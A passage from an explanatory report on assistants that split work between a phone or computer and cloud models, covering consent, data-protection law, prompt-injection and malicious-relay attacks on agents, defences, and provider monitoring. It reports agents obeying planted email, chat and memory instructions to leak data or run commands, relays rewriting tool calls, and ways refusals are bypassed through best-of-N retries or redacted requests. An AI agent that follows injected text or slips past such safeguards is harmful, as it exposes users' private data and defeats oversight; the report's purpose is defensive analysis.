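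The system could ask the user only when a sensitivity gate flags a request as private. The same gate as before, which catches 80 per cent of sensitive requests, would correctly trigger 36 prompts. If it also wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless requests, the user would see about 46 prompts in all instead of 150. The system would still send nine sensitive requests without asking, so this design also needs a record of what was sent.

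Fewer prompts do not make each decision easier. To judge the ChatGPT request properly, the tenant has to know what is in the attachment, whether the phone has an account connected, and whether that account allows training. A better prompt would show the consequence, for example "OpenAI may keep this document and train on it", and the parts of the thread the phone is about to send.

Unlike a cloud-only service, a hybrid system can also offer a local answer. The phone could show its own summary first, with a button to send the thread to a larger model. The tenant would decide after seeing whether the local summary was good enough. The larger local model in the PAPILLON tests did almost as well alone as with the cloud's help, so people might seldom need the button. Poor local drafts would waste time and battery power, though. The approach also suits only tasks that someone is waiting for, which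 excludes features like overnight notification sorting, when the user isn't there to decide.

Rules for each app would further reduce the number of decisions. The tenant might let Notes use the cloud but keep Messages and health data on the phone. These rules get complicated when an assistant draws on several apps at once. If a request includes both an email that can go to the cloud and a medical record that can't, the software has to leave out the record or process the whole request on the phone. The rules also have to cover fallback.

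A visible indicator informs users without interrupting them or requiring a response. Knodel and colleagues note that answers from ChatGPT carried a small banner even when the user had turned off Siri's confirmation question. A similar mark on answers from PCC would appear too late for the tenant to stop that request. But over a few weeks, people would learn from it which kinds of request leave the phone, and they could then use the per-app rules more sensibly.

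### Consent in encrypted messaging

End-to-end encrypted chats need stricter defaults because the service has already promised that outsiders can't read them. In recommendations first published in December 2024, Knodel and colleagues argue that AI features in these services should generally be off until the user opts in. In their view, agreeing to use the messaging service should not count as agreeing to use its assistant, and the service should ask separately about each further feature. They also recommend that services ask again after a reasonable period and make it as easy to refuse later as it was to accept.

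Knodel and colleagues treat disclosure as a separate duty. They argue that a service should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, an outside party uses message content for AI, and that a footnote is not enough. For example, when someone first opened a chat with Meta AI in November 2024, WhatsApp showed a screen that said "personal messages" remained encrypted. A user could easily think this covered private questions to the assistant, which went to Meta. Knodel and colleagues would have the screen say plainly that this conversation is not encrypted in the same way and that users should leave out sensitive information.

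They also applied the recommendations to Apple's system as it stood in early 2025:

- Turning Apple Intelligence on by default broke the opt-in recommendation, even for features that run on the device.
- PCC offered a different kind of security, because it relies on trusted hardware. They wanted Apple to state prominently when an encrypted app's content might go there.
- The ChatGPT extension met the opt-in recommendation. However, it exposed message content to another company, which might train on it if the user had signed in.

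Knodel and colleagues would also explain these limits to people who have turned off Apple Intelligence, since their friends' assistants may still process their messages. Unless the messaging app lets a group block assistants for everyone, the group can only agree on a rule against this and trust its members to follow it.

An opt-in default at least protects people who do nothing. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because nobody can take back a message once an outside party has read it.

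### When a professional's device escalates

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activity, so a tenant who has an assistant summarise a landlord's messages has no duties under it. A doctor or lawyer who does the same with a patient's or client's messages has legal duties, and tapping "Allow" does not fulfil them.

A receptionist at a clinic in Lyon might use an office app to summarise a patient's emails about a new inhaler. The app normally uses a local model, but if that model fails, the app falls back to a commercial cloud model in the United States. The clinic's legal position then changes, even though the receptionist sees the same summary as usual.

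Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the clinic may use only the personal data it needs for the task. If the receptionist needs to know when the patient wants an appointment, sending two years of correspondence is hard to justify. Article 13 requires the clinic to tell patients which recipients, or categories of recipient, will get their data. The clinic can't do this accurately if it doesn't know about the fallback.

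The cloud provider would normally be a processor, a company that handles data on the clinic's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that binds the provider to the clinic's documented instructions, and the provider needs the clinic's authorisation before it brings in another company. The terms of a receptionist's personal chatbot account would not meet this requirement. Because the server is outside the EU, the transfer also needs a separate legal basis, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contract terms.

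A clinic in the United States would face a similar problem under the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA. It needs a business associate agreement with a company that handles identifiable patient data for it, and that company must bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. Guidance from the US health department treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key. By the same reasoning, a clinic may still need an agreement even if a server's operator can't read the requests.

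Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer can't seek that consent if a local system escalates to a cloud model in the background.

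These duties give an organisation good reason to decide centrally rather than leave the choice to individual users. Apple's engineers told developers that organisations can restrict Apple Intelligence and Siri through device-management software. Apple also excludes accounts managed by an employer or school from Creator Studio subscriptions, and OpenAI applies its enterprise privacy commitments when someone connects a business account. The Lyon clinic would still have to ask the maker of its office app what happens when the local model fails. If the app then sends the request to a server the clinic has no contract for, the clinic would need to have the app return an error instead.

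## Attacks on an agent split between device and cloud

If the Lyon clinic's app sends patients' emails to the wrong company, that company can read them. An agent that can also send messages and run commands adds another danger, because anyone who influences its instructions can act with the clinic's permissions. A split agent repeats this loop until the task is done:

1. Software on the device gathers the user's request, private data and the results of earlier tool calls.
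2. The device sends all of this to the cloud model, sometimes through a relay service.
3. The cloud model outputs an instruction, such as a tool call that sends a message.
4. The instruction travels back to the device.
5. Software on the device carries it out with the user's permissions and adds the result to the next request.

Attackers can interfere in both directions. Hostile text from an email or web page can travel to the cloud model along with the user's data, and a dishonest relay service or compromised provider can change the instruction sent back to the device. Encrypting the connection prevents neither attack, because the device itself encrypts the hostile text, and the relay service or provider is one end of the encrypted connection.

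### How a stranger's email can send out private data

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives the user's request and the material it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them. Suppose a stranger posing as a heating engineer emails the tenant and includes a line telling the agent to confirm the visit by replying with the balance from the latest bank statement. When the tenant asks the agent to arrange the repair, the cloud model treats that line as an instruction and outputs a search for bank statements. The tenant's machine runs the search and sends back the result, and the cloud model outputs a reply to the stranger that contains the balance.

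If the device blocks that reply, the stranger learns nothing, but the cloud provider has already received a bank statement it did not need for the repair.

Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) distinguishes two effects of injection. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself, so an agent asked to summarise an email might instead visit a web page whose address contains the email's text.

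Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority for them. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the folder's billing file, and it overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. An agent is easier to trick than a compiler because any sentence in its input might change what it does.

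The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that let a stranger steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending information out. An assistant that reads mail but cannot send anything out cannot give the stranger the bank balance. In March 2025, Willison guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* that security might explain the delay, because the new Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers. Apple's engineers now teach Willison's test to developers, but they widen the third condition to any action with side effects, such as deleting photos.

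It can be hard to spot how an attack sends data out. Scientific American describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in 2025. A single email planted instructions that the assistant followed later, when the recipient asked about something else. The data left through an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

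### How often injection works

In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a low rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If each email had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 50 emails would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

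In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a running copy of OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent, with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts they controlled. They connected it to five cloud models in turn and tried 169 attacks on each. The attacks aimed to steal wallet files, turn off the firewall, run a hostile script, forward a summary of the inbox or transfer cryptocurrency.

| Where the hostile text was | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
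|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Document on the machine | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have replaced these and may resist better, but a better model might not prevent the attacks through group chat. Zhao and colleagues traced the success of those attacks to OpenClaw's software, which labelled messages from anyone in a group as coming from the user, while it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. With Claude Opus 4.6, 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chat. Correcting the label in the local software might therefore have protected a user of that model more than switching to a different cloud model.

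An injection can also persist after the conversation ends. OpenClaw keeps its memory, rules of behaviour and add-on skills in files on the user's machine, and loads them into the cloud model's context at the start of each session. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, poisoned these files in one session and gave the agent a related task in another. One false memory made unauthorised refunds look like the owner's normal practice.

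When nothing was poisoned, the agent carried out the harmful action without asking in 24.6 per cent of cases, averaged over four models. The rate was 74.4 per cent with a poisoned memory, 64.3 per cent with poisoned rules and 68.3 per cent with a malicious skill. The researchers sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use to talk to the agent, so an attacker who could only send an email might find it harder to plant the false memory. Changing cloud providers would not remove a planted memory, because the files stay on the device.

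### When the reply changes on the way back

Many developers reach cloud models through a relay service, also called an API router. It gives them one key for many models, and sometimes lower prices or access in countries that a provider does not serve. Unlike the relays that hide a phone's address from Apple, an API router can read the requests and replies it carries, because it ends the device's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider. It can therefore copy a password from a request or change a command in a reply.

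*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine, including one paid service, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Two of the nine hid the attack. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), an account of the study, explains that one service did not attack during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent ran commands without asking and the project used the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both attacks. The researchers could have missed other hidden triggers, so nine is a minimum for this sample. Most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise services, so 2 per cent is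 not an estimate for relay services in general.

A user may not know which services handle a request, because a reseller can pass it to another reseller and only the first is visible from the device. Researchers set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that this traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, 401 of which ran commands without asking the user. Anyone controlling those relays could have run commands on the users' machines.

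Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured what agents do with an altered reply. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per set-up. Some replies contained only the malicious call, while others contained the genuine reply with the call added, in some cases with the explanation rewritten to match.

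Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls. More cautious settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it relies on instructions to the model, which do not stop a command added after the model has replied. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but these requests went through the same dishonest relay. The tests excluded settings in which a person approves each action.

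The user might not notice anything wrong. In tests with Claude Code and four cloud models, an injected command reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

### Proving where a reply came from

One remedy is to make the relay unable to read or change the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that puts the part of the relay that handles text inside a trusted execution environment. A small program on the user's device checks the environment's attestation before sending anything. The operator still manages accounts and billing but never has the text in readable form.

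In tests, an ordinary relay could steal secrets, rewrite commands, swap software packages for malicious ones, and hide these changes by making them only under certain conditions. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, while the same relay without protection added 4. For a 4-megabyte request, AEGIS added 183 milliseconds. The program that users have to trust is 851 lines long, short enough for outsiders to read in full.

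Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Their relay also reveals the size and timing of each piece of a reply. The relay's operator can exploit this more easily than the network observers in the Whisper Leak tests, because it can read the sizes directly and use its own accounts to collect examples for training a classifier.

Alternatively, the provider could sign each tool call. As Crosley describes the proposal by Liu, Shou and colleagues, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments and a random number from the user's device. The device would reject a changed command because the signature would no longer match. The random number would stop a relay from reusing an old reply. The researchers knew of no major provider that offered this. Signing would not stop a relay from copying secrets out of a request.

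Neither method protects the user from the provider. An intruder who controlled the provider's servers could send malicious commands with valid signatures to every connected agent. PCC's attestation makes this harder, but approved software can still run a model that follows a planted instruction.

### Marking untrusted text as data

Apple tells developers that its own features treat untrusted content as data, not as instructions. One way to do this is spotlighting, which puts tags around untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything inside them. In Apple's framework, a function called historyTransform lets an app add the tags before each call to the model. The function can also replace private details with placeholders.

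Tags help, but they are still text that the model has to interpret. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) reports that marking untrusted text with delimiters cut the success rate of one combined attack on OpenClaw from 66.8 to 33.5 per cent. A "sandwich" defence, which typically repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, cut it to 22.0 per cent. Apple's engineers acknowledge that an attacker can write an injection that cancels the tags. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a joint test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of 12 published defences.

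The device can also treat the cloud's replies as data. When a local model consults a cloud model, the app can pass the answer back as quoted text and block the local model from calling tools while reading it. Asking the local model to judge whether the answer is safe is less reliable, because an attacker can fool that model too. RSAC's *We Used Prompt Injection to Hijack Apple Intelligence* reports that an attack on Apple's on-device model worked on 76 of 100 prompts before Apple updated its software.

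In a split agent, the cloud model's reply has to be an instruction, so quoting it is not enough. Ordinary code on the device can still check that the reply names a permitted tool and that each argument has the right form. This check rejects a calendar tool call that contains a shell command, but not a correctly formatted message to the wrong person.

### Checking each action on the device

A local gate examines every tool call before it runs and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Apple's framework provides a function for this called onToolCall, and if the function returns an error, the tool does not run. Because this check is ordinary code, text in an email cannot make the app skip it.

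Apple adds its own risk check to actions that other apps offer to Siri. Each type of action has a built-in risk level, which is higher for deleting data, sending it out or changing shared content. The system assesses the risk from this level and the current situation, and asks for confirmation if the risk is high. Apps can also require the user to unlock the phone first.

Zhao and colleagues tested a gate of this kind in OpenClaw, together with a filter on incoming text. The gate used fixed rules, including seven they wrote for resources such as the wallet and the firewall. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 tool calls to the user for approval and blocked one.

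That is a small burden, but the researchers wrote the rules for the same attacks they tested, and they tried only one model. Many tools used in the ordinary tasks had no special rules, so a user who wanted to protect more things would get more prompts.

Gates did much worse against a wider range of altered replies. Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of gate with Claude Code. One was an allowlist that permitted only approved web domains and software packages. The other used a separate model to review each call over a direct connection that avoided the relay.

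| Gate | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls as a share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |

Liu, Shou and colleagues also tested an allowlist, which blocked every malicious call and wrongly stopped only 1 per cent of harmless ones. The results probably differ because the attacks were different. All of Liu, Shou and colleagues' samples downloaded or installed something that was not on the list, while Fu and colleagues also inserted faulty code and edits to files, which may not mention a domain or a package. Liu, Shou and colleagues' allowlist blocked nothing when they assumed an attacker who knew the rules and put the malicious file on an approved domain.

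A person can catch some of what the rules miss if the confirmation prompt shows what will happen. An app should take the recipient, the amount and the full text from the tool call, not from the model's explanation, because a dishonest relay can rewrite the explanation to match the malicious call. For the tenant, "Send your bank balance to an address you have never written to?" would be much more useful than "Allow the assistant to confirm the appointment?"

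A skill that contains its own program can avoid these checks. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave the agent a safety checklist to apply before acting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checklist cut the success rate of poisoned-memory attacks from 89.2 to 17.5 per cent, but malicious skills still succeeded in 63.8 per cent of cases. The checklist did not cover the programs inside those skills because the model never examined them. Containing such a program requires a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the program can use.

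Another defence was to tell the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing the memory and rule files. This cut the average success rate of attempts to plant hostile text from 87 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate updates from 100 to about 6 per cent. Owners could restore some of the legitimate updates by approving each one, though they would have to respond to more prompts.

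### Giving the agent narrower keys

The damage a successful attack can do depends on the credentials involved, such as passwords or access keys. Anyone who holds a key can use it, as with the tokens that Serpent copied from Macs. The decoy relays exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions because agents had included the credentials in their traffic.

The device can keep a mail password from the relay and the cloud provider by never giving it to the model. The cloud model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the tool adds the password on the device, so the password is never in a request to the model. This protection fails if the agent later opens a file that contains a password.

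Narrower permissions help when an attacker misuses the agent without stealing anything. The tenant could give it a key that opens only the folder with the boiler emails and lets it save drafts but not send them. A payment card with a $50 limit caps the loss from a false invoice at $50. But the agent will fail at tasks that need wider access, and people may respond by giving it a broader key than it usually needs.

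This problem is larger for organisations that run their own relay, because one machine holds the keys for everyone. Crosley reports that in August 2026 the makers of LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Giving each team a separate key with its own spending limit would have reduced the damage.

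Limiting an agent's keys does not remove the confused deputy problem. If the agent needs permission to email the user's landlord, a prompt injection can still make it send the landlord private information.

### Labelling data by where it came from

Information-flow rules address that case by following data through the whole task. The device attaches a label to each item that records its source. Anything made from several items takes all their labels:

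label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means the sets of labels are combined. Before sending anything, the device checks that every label permits that destination. In the boiler example, emails from the landlord may be sent back to the landlord, but bank statements may not be sent anywhere. A reply that draws on both has both labels, so the device blocks it, however convincing the injected instruction was. A second rule covers control. If text from a stranger may have influenced the choice of tool or recipient, the device asks the user.

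The device cannot determine which parts of a request influenced the cloud model's reply, so to be safe it has to give the reply every label in the request. Since many agents resend the whole history at each step, the labels accumulate. If one document in ten comes from a stranger, an agent that reads ten documents has a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one from a stranger. Once it has read one, almost every later action would need approval.

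One way to prevent this is to have the cloud model plan the task before it receives any untrusted text. It could use the tenant's request alone to produce a plan to find the landlord's latest email, extract the proposed dates, compare them with the calendar and reply to the landlord's saved address. The device then follows the plan. A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and may return only dates. A planted instruction could still produce a wrong date, but it could not add a recipient or a search for bank statements.

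This prevents the agent from handling requests like "do whatever the landlord asks", where the next step depends on what the email says. A dishonest relay could also defeat the arrangement by altering the plan in transit.

The device also has to store labels with the text they apply to. In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley recounts an example from Apple's talk in which an injection makes the agent set a kitchen timer with an instruction in its name. Setting a timer looks harmless, but the instruction enters a new conversation when the user later asks for a list of timers. Unless the device has stored the label with the name, it will treat the attacker's text as the user's own.

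There is little evidence about how well labels work in split agents. The gate that Zhao and colleagues tested records whether a session has handled untrusted content, but its rules also consider other factors, and they did not measure the effect of this record separately. PrivScope also checks where facts came from, but its tests did not cover tasks with repeated calls to the cloud.

### Green's business dinner

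An agent can also reveal secrets when nobody has attacked it and every server is secure. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this argument on the blog Cryptography Engineering on 9 June 2026, the day after Apple announced the new Siri.

Green imagines asking an agent to organise a business dinner for six. The agent reads the user's messages to find out when the guests are free and what they can eat. One guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, and the messages also reveal that he is having an affair. A system like PCC can process all of this without exposing it to the operator. But the agent then has to find a restaurant, so it queries a search engine or a more powerful public model. The easiest way to get a good answer is to send a long list of facts about the guests. The company that receives the query then learns details from private messages, even though the private inference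 worked perfectly.

Green is concerned about three groups. Advertisers and search companies could learn what people want from conversations they could never read before. Strangers could use prompt injection to make the agent send them data. Governments could require companies to have agents look for signs of crime and report them. Green notes that the UK can already order companies to change their systems, and that Apple proposed in 2021 to scan users' photos for images of child abuse.

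Apple's stated defences mainly address attempts to send data to strangers. If an injected instruction tells Siri to send Mike's messages to an unknown address, the risk check should trigger a confirmation. In June 2025, Google described a similar mix of defences for Gemini: classifiers that screen incoming text, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, removal of suspicious links, and confirmation of sensitive actions. Both companies rely partly on the model and partly on the user to notice something wrong.

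These measures protect much less against search companies, because the user wants the restaurant search to happen. Apple's search terms allow the company to receive and keep the query. One reader replied to Green, without giving a source, that Siri uses Apple's own index of the web and has no access to the public internet. If so, Apple, rather than an outside search engine, would learn about the dinner. Google runs both the assistant and the search engine, and Green thinks this puts it in the best position to profit from such queries.

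A filter like PrivScope could shorten the query to a table for six on Thursday with no Szechuan peppercorn. This would keep the affair out of the query, but the search company would still learn about the dinner and the allergy. Running every model on the phone would not prevent this either, because a local agent also has to search for restaurants.

The danger from governments is more speculative. Green argues, correctly, that private inference would not prevent a company's agent from reporting its users, but does not claim that any agent does so. A company could add reporting instructions to the assistant's software on the phone, which Apple's public log of server software does not cover. A gate on the phone would not reliably stop this either, because the same company writes the gate.

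## Who can monitor and audit a split agent

If the company that makes an assistant also writes its safety checks, someone outside the company needs to be able to find out what the assistant did. In a split agent, each party sees only part of a task. Redaction and disguises protect users from a curious cloud provider but also leave it with less evidence of attacks or misuse.

### What each party sees

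Suppose the receptionist at the Lyon clinic asks an office agent to answer routine emails. One of them claims to come from a laboratory and asks for Thursday's patient list. The agent uses placeholders, as PAAC does:

1. Software on the office computer replaces the names and addresses in the email and sends the result to a cloud model.
2. The cloud model outputs an instruction to send PATIENT_LIST to ADDRESS_3.
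3. The computer fills in the real values and emails the list to a stranger.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | The original request, the agent's final report, the sent-mail folder | What went to the cloud, and which email led to which action |
| Maker of the computer's operating system | Usage statistics | The emails, and why the agent acted |
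| Cloud provider | The redacted email, the model's reasoning, the instruction it returned | The real address, and whether the computer sent anything |
| Clinic's administrator | Apps in use, network connections, the mail server's log | The cloud model's context and reasoning |

To stop the message, someone had to know that the request came from an outsider, that the address was unfamiliar and that the attachment contained patient data. The provider could see only that an email contained a request for a list. The administrator could find the address in the mail log afterwards, but nothing in the log would connect it to the planted request.

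The office computer handled all three facts, so it is the best place to check and record the action. It lacks only the cloud model's reasoning, which the provider may not return. But the agent's software may discard the facts when the task ends, and if it keeps them, the clinic has another store of patient data to protect.

If an agent resends its whole history, as many do, the provider could reconstruct most of the task from its logs, but those logs would contain the patient list.

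Hiding the purpose of a request also makes misuse harder to detect. Someone planning a fraud could disguise it the way PriCon disguises innocent tasks, and the provider's misuse filter would then receive only a question about routing messages.

### Limiting abuse without knowing the user

A provider normally investigates misuse by reading its logs, finding the account responsible and suspending it. Apple can't do this with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), because PCC deletes the requests and hides which account sent them.

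Apple has kept a possible way to block devices that send harmful requests. Each encrypted request contains the Token Granting Token (TGT), the device credential described earlier, which Apple reserves for future measures against abuse, according to its documentation. A PCC node could in principle detect a harmful request and report its TGT, and Apple could then stop issuing the One-Time Tokens that the device needs for further requests.

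Apple already limits volume in this way. In tests by Dittmar and colleagues, one TGT allowed about 1,000 requests a day. Sending 400 consecutive requests in a day could also trigger a less predictable limit, which disabled the TGT for one to two months. These limits would slow down someone running an automated service on stolen tokens, but a person who asked five dangerous questions a day would never reach them.

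Blocking a TGT because of what a request contained would have three weaknesses:

- Apple's blind signatures prevent it from matching the TGT to an account, so it could block the credential but not the person. Dittmar and colleagues obtained six TGTs in a row from one device before Apple stopped issuing them.
- If a thief had copied the credential, as in the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the block would fall on the victim.
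- A user who altered the software on a Mac could blank out the random number that distinguishes one TGT from another, because the servers don't enforce the signature check.

Apple could fix the last weakness by turning that check on. But Apple's own requirements let the system use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and reporting a TGT would still send information about that request outside the system. Users would need to know which subjects could trigger a report.

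### Looking for patterns across requests

Some commercial providers offer zero data retention, which means they discard a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. They can still run automatic checks on each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests, and providers can't compare requests they have discarded. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt. If each version had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 versions would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

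For this reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep prompts and answers for 30 days when businesses use Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or later models of that class. Its staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Many regulated companies objected. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic followed in September with a similar scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

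| Arrangement | Who stores the content | What the provider's staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for these models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Flagged conversations, under controls |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses, in its own cloud account | No content; flags go to the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form with the customer holding the keys | The category and severity of an alert |
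| PCC | Nobody, once the server has answered | No content |

The 30-day rule was still the default in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but eligible customers could temporarily use zero data retention while the new scheme rolled out. OpenAI planned to start rolling out its own scheme in September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the scheme does not cover consumer plans. OpenAI also makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for staff review because US law requires it to report them.

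Both companies' schemes still depend on someone keeping the content. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Software also has to read the content, even if no employee does. The customer is often an app developer or an employer. If the tenant's phone escalates through another company's app, "customer-controlled" storage puts the boiler thread in the developer's cloud account, where the developer holds the keys.

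Keeping the logs can also protect customers. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, whose use is hard to spot without comparing traffic over time. If a clinic's key leaked, for example, the logs could show that someone was using it at three in the morning.

Somebody then has to investigate the alerts. If 100 of a million sessions involve serious misuse, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest produces about 1,090 alerts, of which only 90 are real. A provider that can't read the content can't tell which ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to provide the staff to review them. A large bank already has people for this, but a small clinic probably doesn't. Sending alerts only to the customer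 also achieves nothing if the customer is the wrongdoer. OpenAI's scheme handles that case better because OpenAI still receives enough information to suspend an account.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure as an engineer, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. For example, a customer appealing a suspension may have to show OpenAI the prompts that these measures were meant to keep private.

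Providers can also check who the user is instead of what the user writes. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks cybersecurity professionals for additional identification and a description of their work before giving them its most capable models for sensitive tasks. These identity checks would be difficult to combine with PCC's anonymity.

### Different safeguards on each side

The local and cloud models may come from different companies and refuse different requests. Suppose the local model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and the cloud model refuses 95 per cent. If a user can try both and the models refuse independently, both refuse 85.5 per cent of harmful requests (0.90 × 0.95). The other 14.5 per cent get an answer, which is more than with either model alone. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, which would bring the figure closer to 10 per cent, the share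 the local model answers on its own.

Requiring both models to agree has the opposite effect. If one model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests and the other 3 per cent, the combined system wrongly refuses about 5 per cent.

Rewriting a request can also remove the detail that shows it is dangerous. Suppose a user tells the local model about a plan to make a housemate ill and asks about doses of a medicine. A privacy filter might remove the mention of the housemate and send only the question about doses. The cloud model would then answer a question it might have refused if it had received the whole request. The local model did receive the whole request, but it may have weaker safeguards.

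There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Dittmar and colleagues gave 31 moral dilemmas about a runaway tram to Apple's server model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the models' choices differed on 14 of them. A handover can therefore change the judgement behind an answer, but the test didn't measure refusals or include a local model.

A cloud provider's safeguards can also change which model replies. According to Lushbinary, when Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5 for subjects such as biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A developer who tested the split agent with Fable 5 may therefore not have tested the model that handles the agent's most sensitive requests.

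### Changes that users don't hear about

An agent that passes a review in June can work differently in November even if nobody at the clinic has changed it. The provider may replace the model, the app's developer may add a fallback, or the terms may change. For instance, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its temporary zero-retention option, which would change what happens to the clinic's emails even if the app stayed the same.

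Announcements don't reliably show when a change takes effect. Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions to PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026 and found no change in the model, although a new one was announced in January. An organisation could easily copy their method by regularly sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers. This would detect a new model more reliably than a new route, because the same model could give the same answers from a different company's data centre.

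In a June 2026 thread on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked what developers and users can learn about where PCC processed a particular request, and whether businesses can rely on any rules about the region. Attestation establishes which software a server runs, so it doesn't by itself answer either question. Apple's PCC guide describes settings and downloaded files that manage a server's behaviour while it runs, according to a copy of the contents page on ConductAtlas. An auditor would need to know about changes to those as well as to the main software.

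### Who is responsible when an action fails

After the agent sends the patient list to the stranger, several parties can reasonably blame someone else. The receptionist asked only for routine replies. The app's developer chose the cloud model and wrote the gate that let the message through. The provider's model produced the instruction from text that the developer's software had redacted. The administrator gave the agent permission to send attachments.

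The clinic still has its legal duties to the patients whichever part failed, but the repair depends on which part it was. If the gate never received the information that the address was new, the developer has to change the software. If the gate showed an approval prompt and the receptionist accepted it, a clearer prompt might help. If the administrator had switched approval off, the clinic has to change its settings. Without a record that connects these steps, each party can examine its own part, find that it worked as intended and leave the fault in place.

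### Auditing a feature from its documents

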